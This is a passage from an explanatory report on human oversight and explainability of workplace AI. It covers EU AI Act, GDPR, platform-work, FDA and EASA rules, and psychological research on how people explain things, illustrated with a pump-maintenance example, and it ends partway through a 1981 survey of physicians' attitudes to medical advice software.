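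- to intervene or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button

This is a weaker requirement than having operators understand the AI's grounds for each answer. A provider might try to meet the first and third points with good accuracy figures and a confidence score. Google DeepMind's fact-checking system used this kind of information to pass its doubtful sentences to human raters. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

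Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and the Act requires only that awareness of it be made possible. Awareness may not help much, given the earlier finding that neither training nor instructions prevent the bias. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist reads in a shift.

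*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. This duty covers, for example, a warehouse worker whose performance is rated by software but who may never see its output.

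*Article 86* gives a person the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision affecting them on an AI system's output. The right covers most kinds of Annex III system and applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but they need not describe how the model works.

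### When the duties begin

Most of this is not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. A benefits office will therefore have to comply eight months before a hospital that uses AI to read scans.

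Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The start date of Article 86 is harder to determine. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, but its copy of the Act predates the amendment. The amendment postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so read literally, the right already exists. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A court may have to decide when the right takes effect.

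The engineer with the pump may never benefit from Article 14. According to the amendment's recitals, AI is a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software intended solely to optimise performance or make a service more efficient does not count. A pump model would probably count if it were sold to prevent a dangerous burst, but not if it were sold to avoid lost output. The Commission must write equivalent requirements for AI safety components in machinery into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

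The AI literacy duty, in force since February 2025, does apply to ordinary workplace AI. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The amendment reduced this to taking measures that help staff develop that literacy.

### Data protection and platform work

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, protects the people affected by decisions. Article 22 gives them the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific legislation. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles those affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

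The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. A phone company refused a customer because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient, and the court that had to enforce the decision asked an expert what she should receive. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check whether the information was accurate.

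According to the Court's summary of its ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The explanation must therefore be both faithful and comprehensible. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to show how much different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

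None of this gives the phone company's own staff a right to understand the score. Involving a person in the decision can even weaken the customer's position, because Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. The Court limited this effect in an earlier case, SCHUFA. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. Article 22 would therefore probably still apply if an employee always follows the score, but it might not if the employee investigates each application.

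Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that people take with an AI's help, so it could fill part of this gap. However, its practical effect will probably be limited, according to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and applies only to high-risk systems.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, protects both the workers affected by automated decisions and the people who oversee the systems. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery firms. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can get an explanation of decisions that an automated system took or supported, discuss them with a contact person, and request a review, which the company must answer within two weeks. The company's overseers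 must have the competence, training and authority to override the system, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. The AI Act has no such protection, although it may help an inspector whose manager complains about every stopped line more than a better heatmap would.

### The American test for clinical software

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software's advice can replace a regulator's review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it does not analyse medical images or signals, works with medical information such as symptoms and test results, supports a health professional with recommendations, and is intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" of the advice, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

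The Food and Drug Administration interprets these criteria in its current, nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency recommends for the fourth criterion that developers describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. The output should also give relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected inputs. Developers may use other approaches, and some may have to run usability tests to check whether theirs works.

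Much of this information is about reliability, which Durán and Jongsma think justifies belief in a black box's results. The guidance lists machine learning as one of the general methods a developer might name. The developers of the pneumonia networks could have described their method, data and excellent test results without revealing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The guidance adds that clinicians benefit from understanding how the software applied its logic to the particular patient. A developer who followed that advice might have shown a doctor the asthma rule.

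Time pressure can rule out the exemption. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), by Faruq and Deoras of the FDA, says the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it remains a regulated device, because urgency leaves the clinician too little time to consider other information and so increases automation bias. A sepsis alarm is a device for the same reason.

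The first of these examples also depends on a recent FDA concession. Strictly, software that gives one specific output instead of a set of options fails the third criterion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the 2022 guidance drew criticism. The FDA now says that it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This will spare doctors some unnecessary lists of options, but it also removes an alternative that might have made them reconsider.

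Software that fails the test can still be legal. AI that reads scans always fails the first criterion, however clear its explanations are, but the FDA has authorised many such products as devices. The FDA therefore oversees this software even though radiologists can check its advice against the scan, while the exemption is for software whose advice is based on records and guidelines.

### Explanations for pilots and controllers

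The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses explanations for operators more directly. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from "operational" explanations for end users such as pilots and air traffic controllers. EASA expects a company seeking approval to determine whether each output relevant to the user's task needs an explanation. The company should then match the level of detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the timing to the urgency. A controller with two aircraft on converging paths may need only the conflict and a proposed heading at that moment, with the reasons available on request.

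The paper is guidance rather than law. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI. The amendment to the AI Act requires the Commission to take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, when it writes certain aviation rules on AI safety components.

### Two people, two explanations

| Rule | What the operator or overseer must be able to do | What the affected person can obtain |
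|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | Interpret the output, notice malfunctions, override | Notice that the system is in use |
| AI Act, Article 86 | – | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | – | The logic of an automated decision, and usually a way to contest it |
| Platform Work Directive | Override decisions without being punished | An explanation, a contact person and a review |
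| FDA guidance | Review the basis of the advice | – |
| EASA concept paper | Use the explanation in the time available | – |

An operator needs an explanation before the decision, often within seconds, to judge whether the AI is wrong. The affected person needs one afterwards, and has days or weeks to decide whether to accept the decision, contest it, or change something and reapply. A good explanation for one of them can be useless to the other. If a benefits applicant learns that they would have been approved with a declared income €200 lower, they know which figure to check. The official deciding whether the software is right would learn more from a copy of the payslip, because the €200 difference shows where the threshold lies but not whether the recorded income is correct.

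Complying with one duty is therefore poor evidence of complying with the other. A benefits office could truthfully tell every rejected applicant that the software flagged a mismatch between two documents and that the office refused the claim for that reason, even if its officials had approved every flag without opening the documents.

### Whether the rules assume an ability people lack

Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a survey of 41 such policies. Green argues that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests they cannot. If so, the policies do harm, because a nominal overseer makes a flawed system look safe and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for it. For example, if a fraud-detection model wrongly accuses families, the agency can point out that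 an official approved each case.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach. The approach is easier to apply to a benefits agency than to a private factory, because a factory has no electorate to give that approval.

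One reply is that oversight works only under certain conditions, so the law should specify them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes four: the overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Explanations mainly help with knowledge. They don't help an inspector who has no authority to stop the line, is exhausted at the end of a night shift, or earns a bonus for keeping the line running. Articles 14 and 26 address power and knowledge fairly directly, but they barely address fatigue and don't cover bonuses.

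Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2025) make oversight easier to measure in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* by treating it as a signal detection problem, in which the overseer has to tell inaccurate or unfair outputs from acceptable ones. This separates the ability to tell them apart from a general readiness to object. It uses the two rates from the earlier calculation, the share of wrong answers that the overseer overrules (*d*) and the share of right answers that the overseer overrules (*f*).

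An employer could measure both by mixing cases with known answers into the normal work, as airports do when they insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If an AI is 99% accurate, an inspector would have to review about 5,000 ordinary cases to see 50 errors, and someone would still have to identify them. Planting 50 errors is much quicker. If the inspector catches 30, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. This estimate may be too high, because planting errors makes them more common, and people tend to miss more of what they seldom see.

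Tests like this would answer Green's objection only where operators passed them, and Green also wants evidence before an agency adopts a system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it sets no error-detection rate and prescribes no test. Much will depend on whether the delayed technical standards require providers to measure how many errors overseers catch or only to document the tools overseers were given.

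## How people explain things to each other, and what that means for design

Most of these rules leave developers to decide what a good explanation looks like. The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks that developers, who understand a model best, are poor judges of what helps someone who doesn't. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most research on explainable AI relied on the researchers' own intuition instead of this work.

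*Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) based this charge on a check of a workshop's reading list. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no research on how people explain things, and only one built its method on such research. Four evaluated their explanations with data on human behaviour. The list was short, and researchers can learn about people without citing psychologists, as did one paper's researchers, who cited no such research but ran their own series of experiments with people.

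The complaint about testing now applies much less than it did. A recent systematic review, *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems*, included 229 experimental studies with human participants. However, it notes that these participants were often general users without the expertise the real decisions require.

Miller reviews research on everyday explanations, in which one person tells another why a particular thing happened, and assumes that people will expect similar explanations from a machine. Most of the experiments in the review did not involve AI, so design rules based on them still need testing.

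### Why this and not that

According to the philosopher Peter Lipton, someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than some alternative, which philosophers call the "foil". In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That is a good answer for someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not for someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too. Lipton says a contrastive explanation must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil.

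An experiment by Chin-Parker and Cantelon supports the idea that people explain things by contrasting them with alternatives, at least when sorting things into categories, which many AI systems also do. Participants asked to describe robots mentioned more features overall, while those asked to explain why a robot belonged to its category concentrated on features that set the categories apart. Van Bouwel and Weber argue that not all why-questions involve a contrast, because people who are merely curious may want the full causal explanation. An operator who doubts an alert, though, usually has some alternative in mind.

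Suppose the pump alert names the motor-side bearing, and the engineer asks why it doesn't name a faulty sensor instead. The 40 points for vibration and 20 for temperature explain why the risk is 70% rather than the starting value of 10%, but they don't answer the engineer's question. A worn bearing and a loose vibration sensor can both produce a high vibration reading. A better answer would be that a separate temperature sensor recorded a steady rise over the same three days, which a loose vibration sensor would not cause. The design rule is to find out which alternative the operator has in mind and show the evidence that distinguishes it from the system's answer.

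This is hard because people often ask "why?" without stating the alternative. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default, but comparing the pump with a healthy one wouldn't answer this engineer's question. The model's training data may also not cover the alternative. If a network was trained only to separate pumps that failed from pumps that didn't, it has no basis for recognizing a faulty sensor, and any comparison it gave would be made up. The plant would need a second model or a way to test the sensor.

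### Choosing one cause from many

People rarely give or expect a complete list of causes. Miller describes a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash, whose causal diagram contains more than 20 events and 30 causes. Kahneman and Tversky used the story to study which causes people pick out. Mr Jones drives through a yellow light, and a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. In one version he has taken an unusual route home, and in the other he has taken his usual route but left early. Readers imagined being his relatives and completed a sentence beginning "if only". Readers of the first version more often changed the route, and readers of the second more often changed the departure time. When asked to imagine being the teenager's family instead, people more often changed the teenager's actions.

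People also prefer unusual causes when they explain real disasters. The space shuttle Challenger could not have exploded without oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" is a better explanation because there is oxygen at every launch.

For the pump, this suggests that the explanation should start with what is unusual about this machine, which may not be the input that contributed most to the prediction. If the pump has always shaken because it stands on a light steel frame, vibration might still rank as the largest contributor, since the model compares the pump with pumps in general. The engineer already knows about the frame and would learn more from being told that the casing is hot. A developer could partly achieve this by measuring each input's contribution against the pump's own past readings.

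Explaining an event by its unusual cause can amount to blaming someone. In an experiment by Samland and Waldmann, a department allows assistants, but not professors, to take pens from a cupboard. A professor and an assistant each take one, leaving none. Participants rated the professor's action as more than three times as strong a cause of the shortage as the assistant's. Software that always listed rule violations first, such as a late lubricant change, could similarly lead a plant to blame a maintenance crew for a fault the crew had little to do with.

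### Causes and probabilities

Miller also concludes that causes make more effective explanations than probabilities. In an example from Josephson and Josephson, someone draws a red ball from a bag and asks why it is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is an unsatisfying answer, while "because someone painted it" is a proper one. But the first answer, a statistic, is a good explanation of why a red ball came out of the bag.

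The engineer's questions divide in the same way. "Seven of the ten most similar pumps failed within a week" is a reasonable answer to why the software raised an alert, but a poor answer to why this pump is in trouble, because it doesn't give a cause such as a lack of lubricant. The display should therefore show a suspected cause next to the 70%, which the engineer still needs to weigh a lost shift against a breakdown. Miller's conclusion is about what makes an explanation effective, and people need more than explanations to make a decision.

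Asking for causes raises another problem, because many models learn only which things occur together. In the pneumonia data, asthma was associated with a lower death rate, and the doctors had to supply the reason. A text generator that turned this pattern into "asthma protects the lungs" would have given people a false explanation of the kind they like.

### Fitting the explanation to the listener

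The psychologist Denis Hilton describes explanation as a conversation. The explainer first works out why something happened and then closes a gap in the other person's knowledge. Hilton argues that the second step follows the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative talk. Miller summarises these roughly as saying only what you believe, only as much as necessary and only what is relevant, and saying it nicely.

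Slugoski and colleagues tested whether people adjust their explanations to what the listener already knows. They gave participants a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. This listener, secretly one of the researchers, supposedly already knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants chose causes they thought the listener didn't know.

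Irrelevant information wastes the listener's time and can also weaken the effect of relevant information on their judgment. Tetlock and Boettger told people that a student called David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant facts about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a later experiment, some participants learned that the researchers had picked the facts at random, and the effect disappeared for them. People had apparently assumed that anyone who mentions a fact has a reason for doing so.

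A screen that lists all twenty of a pump's sensors next to one alarming temperature could weaken the warning in the same way. The engineer needs the few readings relevant to the question, with the others available on request. A vendor's developer needs different information. Theis and colleagues analysed 48 articles and found that developers need information about a model's internal operations, while end users need information about its results or behaviour. Needs also change with experience. Miller warns that a system that explains every decision unprompted may become distracting as its users learn how it behaves. An engineer who has seen fifty bearing alerts probably needs a full explanation only when a new alert differs from the earlier ones.

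### Beliefs and goals

People explain each other's actions in terms of beliefs and desires, and they easily do the same for things that have no mind. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving around a screen. The viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. The psychologist Bertram Malle has since developed the most complete account of such explanations, and he and de Graaf argue that people will expect artificial agents to give them too.

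Small differences in wording can change whether a belief reads as a fact. In one of Malle's examples, "She went back because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker also believes the key is there, while "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open. Similarly, an alert that reads "the bearing is worn" presents an estimate as a fact, while "the model estimates that the bearing is worn" shows the engineer that this is the model's conclusion.

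The model's developers had goals that the engineer may need to know, although it would be misleading to say that the model itself wants to protect the pump. If the developers set a low alarm threshold because they counted a missed breakdown as ten times as costly as a needless stop, one sentence telling the engineer this would explain many false alarms. Feature attribution would not reveal the reason, because it takes the model as given.

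### When people only feel that they understand

The findings so far concern explanations that people give, seek and find natural, but other research shows that people can be satisfied with explanations that are improbable, shallow or empty.

People tend to prefer simple explanations. Read and Marcus-Newhall told people about Cheryl, who had gained weight and felt tired and sick. People preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to one that combined stopping exercise, glandular fever and a stomach virus. That could be sensible, because three separate problems seldom coincide. Tania Lombrozo therefore ran a similar experiment in which she told some participants how common each disease was, and sometimes the combination was more likely than the single disease. People still favoured the single disease unless the combination was much more likely. This preference weakened when Lombrozo gave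 them the probability of the combination directly.

A pump's high vibration reading and hot casing could both come from a worn bearing, which is the simpler explanation, or from a loose sensor and a blocked cooling fan together. Suppose that in any week 1 pump in 1,000 has a worn bearing, 1 in 20 has a loose sensor and 1 in 25 has a blocked cooling fan. If the last two faults are independent, 1 pump in 500 has both, so the pair is twice as common as the worn bearing. Few engineers would multiply those figures in their heads during an alarm, so the software should show the combined probability.

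People also overestimate how well they understand mechanisms. In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported in 2002, people rated their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets, then wrote out how each one works. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth, and found it much stronger for mechanisms than for plain facts.

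The pump explanation could easily produce this illusion. An engineer who sees 40 points for vibration and 20 for temperature may feel that they now understand the model. If asked for the risk with strong vibration but no high temperature, the engineer would probably subtract 20 from 70 and answer 50%. The model's actual output is 40%, because the two readings reinforce each other. Asking operators to predict outputs like this is a better test of an explanation than asking whether they understood it. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven, who similarly argued that someone who understands a topic should be able to answer new questions about it, as in an examination.

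An explanation can persuade people even when it adds no information. In a 1978 study, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask people at a university copying machine for permission to go first. When the request was for five pages, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the reason was merely "because I have to make copies". When the request was for twenty pages, 24% agreed with either no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush. If the same holds for software, empty explanations are most dangerous for routine alerts that seem to require little from the user.

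Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the idea on AI advice in 2019 by giving 30 people a prototype app that recommended food, with a real explanation, an empty one or none. People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. With about ten people in each group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference, and it measured trust, not reliance. Developers can still use empty explanations as a simple control condition. A trial of the pump display could show some engineers the sentence "The risk is high because the analysis of the sensor data indicates a high risk". If the real explanation scores no better than this one, its content is not contributing anything.

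Technical language can have a similar effect. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and circular explanations of psychological findings, and added an irrelevant sentence about the brain to some of them. The added sentence made the circular explanations more satisfying to people without training in neuroscience and to students on a neuroscience course, but not to experts. A pump engineer is an expert on bearings but usually not on neural networks, so they might be impressed by a mention of "deep temporal features" but not by a mistaken claim about lubricant. Explanations should leave out technical detail that the operator cannot use to check the advice.

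### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive explanations in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. Their software predicted which wrong answer a person was likely to have in mind, using a model fitted to earlier choices by laypeople, and explained why the AI's answer was better. For example, it told participants that many people would choose resistance training for Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. It then explained that Pilates would do more for her flexibility.

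The analysis covered 628 people recruited online. Each chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional characters. They did 5 cases alone, then 14 with help, then 5 more alone, except for one group that never had help. The simulated AI was right in 71.4% of cases.

| Help during the 14 middle cases | Later score without help |
|---|---|
| None | 0.32 |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 0.39 |
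| Comparison with a randomly chosen alternative | 0.41 |
| Comparison with the person's own first answer | 0.43 |
| Comparison with the predicted mistake | 0.47 |

The scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People learned significantly more from explanations that anticipated their mistake than from explanations that only gave reasons for the AI's choice. The advantage over explanations that used a random alternative was only marginally significant, so comparing alternatives may account for part of the benefit. The comparison with people who had no help is less reliable, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% only if they had worked with the AI. How much people learned was also unrelated to how competent they felt afterwards, which fits the warnings about the feeling of understanding.

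The explanations did not improve oversight. With the AI's help, people were right 56% of the time when they saw the predicted mistake and 58% when they saw only reasons for the AI's choice, but the difference was not significant. Both groups accepted 58% of the AI's wrong suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment's design made those suggestions hard to reject. When the AI was wrong, the explanation compared its choice with an even worse one, so the comparison never included the correct exercise.

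A pump system built like this might learn that engineers often blame the sensor and explain why the bearing is more likely to be at fault. Over a few months, this could make them better at diagnosis, but when the sensor is faulty, the explanation would steer them away from the right answer. The benefit also depends on whether the task offers something to learn. Buçinca and colleagues expect a smaller benefit in tasks such as hiring, and they did not test whether the gains last.

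### Evidence instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) came to a similar criticism of contrastive explanation, described in the 2018 review as perhaps the most important finding for AI. Miller argues that such explanations mostly persuade. They give evidence for the system's recommendation and against the alternatives, and leave out contrary evidence.

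Miller proposes "evaluative AI", which would give evidence for and against each option that the person wants to consider, usually without a recommendation. Miller explains the idea by comparing two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to decide and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you reasons for and against it. Most decision support resembles Bluster, and evaluative AI would resemble Prudence. At a talk, more than 100 people said they would prefer Prudence and three preferred Bluster. This is weak evidence, since people may like the idea of Prudence and still choose Bluster at the end of a long shift.

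Miller's proposal draws on studies of how experts decide, including Jenny Rudolph's research on trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. The best decisions came from those who settled quickly on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Software that helps people look for such evidence would support a habit that good decision makers already have.

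Miller illustrates the idea with a photograph of a skin lesion. The software narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, and the doctor picks one to examine. If the doctor picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the screen lists the evidence for it (the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the lesion's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour). *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin cancer images.

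Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate such evidence with a measure called the weight of evidence:

$$\mathrm{woe}(h\mid x)=\log\frac{P(x\mid h)}{P(x\mid \bar h)}$$

Here *h* is a hypothesis, *h̄* is all the alternatives together, and *x* is an observation. The measure compares how probable the observation is if the hypothesis is true with how probable it is otherwise. A positive result supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the observation favors neither the hypothesis nor the alternatives.

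This gives the engineer the comparison that the Shapley credits lacked. Suppose the only possibilities are a worn bearing and a faulty sensor, and 90% of cases of each produce a high vibration reading. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the reading that was credited with 40 points does not help tell the two faults apart. If a hot casing occurs with 60% of worn bearings and 15% of faulty sensors, the ratio is 4 in favour of the bearing. If the two faults are equally common, the odds of a worn bearing are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If sensor faults are three times as common, the odds are only 4 to 3, or about 57%, so the engineer needs to see how common each fault is as well as the evidence.

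Le and colleagues tested the approach with 302 laypeople who judged whether 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against each price, with no recommendation.

| Measure | Recommendation and its evidence | Evidence only, price hidden | Evidence for every price |
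|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes taken | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The group with evidence for every price had the best Brier score, which measures how far people's stated confidence was from the truth, and took no longer than the others. Agreement with wrong answers fell by about as much in the middle group, so hiding the recommendation probably accounts for most of that drop. Showing evidence for every price mainly kept people from missing the model's right answers.

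Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how accurate the model is. Compared with showing people a recommendation, showing them evidence for every price led them to avoid about 21 more of every 100 wrong answers but miss about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If these rates stayed the same, the losses would outweigh the gains once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The true threshold is probably lower, because someone who rejects one wrong price can still choose another wrong one. The model in the experiment was right only half the time, but many workplace systems are accurate enough to exceed the threshold.

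People also followed the evidence when it was misleading. For one house, all the evidence the model showed favoured a medium price, and every participant chose it, although the true price was high. An operator who sees no recommendation still depends on the model, because the model supplies the evidence. Le and colleagues' method also treats the inputs as independent under each hypothesis, so it would count two sensors on the same bearing as two separate signs of wear.

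A later trial, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), gave each of 290 people in Britain one of five versions of a task in which they judged whether a theme was present in a text. They had either no AI help, a recommendation with or without extra information, or evidence without a recommendation. The trial measured people's ability to tell the cases apart separately from their bias, meaning their general readiness to say yes. The important difference between the designs was in bias rather than performance, so a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed it.

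Miller limits the proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions that are infrequent enough to allow time for thought, and concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a long-term case study in a clinic, uses evaluative AI as its framework and notes that the approach takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. An engineer deciding whether to stop a production line might accept that effort, but an inspector with ten seconds per part would not have time for it.

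### What a natural explanation leaves out

An explanation that suits the way people explain things to each other has to leave out most of what a neural network did, but it need not be misleading. Lipton argues that a contrastive question, such as "why the bearing and not the sensor?", can have a complete answer that mentions only the difference between the two. An explanation can mislead, however, if its details are chosen to please the listener.

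Suppose again that the model based its 70% mostly on the date of the last service. The date is neither unusual nor a physical cause, and it makes a dull story. A developer who applied the psychological findings carelessly would leave it out and describe the hot bearing instead. The engineer would then get a short, contrastive, causal explanation that is unfaithful to how the model reached its 70%.

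Miller's 2018 review suggests that if the aim is to win a person's trust, persuading them may sometimes matter more than giving the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better. This might be defensible for an app that encourages people to exercise, but it defeats the purpose of an explanation when the listener's job is to catch the system's mistakes.

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people accepted most of the simulated AI's wrong suggestions, even though the accompanying explanations could not describe how the system had arrived at them. The wrong suggestions came from a model of laypeople's choices, but the software worked out the reasons from a model fitted to an expert's choices.

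To find out how much an explanation can safely omit, Kulesza and colleagues varied how correct and complete a music recommender's explanations were, then asked people why it had suggested particular songs. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of the system, but took the most effort. Correct explanations with a lot missing were the least popular and led to more requests for clarification. So although people otherwise seem to like brevity, it can backfire when they are trying to learn how a system works. People may also be willing to read more when deciding whether to stop a production line than when choosing a song, because a mistake is more expensive.

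For the pump, a developer could first test which inputs actually changed the prediction, then choose those relevant to the engineer's question. Any input with a large effect would stay on the screen, even if it made the explanation less coherent. A single line, such as "The time since the last service accounts for most of this estimate", would let the engineer know to measure the bearing before stopping the pump.

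## What operators say they need from an explanation

Most of the experiments behind these design rules used laypeople and invented stories. Developers can also ask operators directly what they need, as makers of medical software have done for more than forty years.

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, using if-then rules collected from medical experts. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the program's explanations began as a debugging tool. The developer Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the code for the rule the program was working on, and the team then realised that an English version would help doctors too.

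Later versions had the commands WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, the program replies that the answer will help classify the organism, lists three facts already established, such as the organism's rod shape, and prints the rule that connects them. Under that rule, if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again brings up the rule that needs this classification. Typing HOW next to one of the facts brings up the reply "You said so" if the doctor supplied the fact, or otherwise the rule that produced it.

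These explanations were faithful, because the program printed the rules it was applying, and doctors could read them. But the explanations didn't justify the rules. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained no record of this. A doctor who knew only the rule could not judge whether a dangerous infection justified an exception. Clancey adds that doctors often couldn't say why the rules they followed were correct.

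### The 1981 survey

In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe asked 146 physicians what a computer system that gives medical advice should be able to do. Eighty-five had signed up for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or local doctors who had not. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The table shows the average ratings for six of them.

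| The system should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
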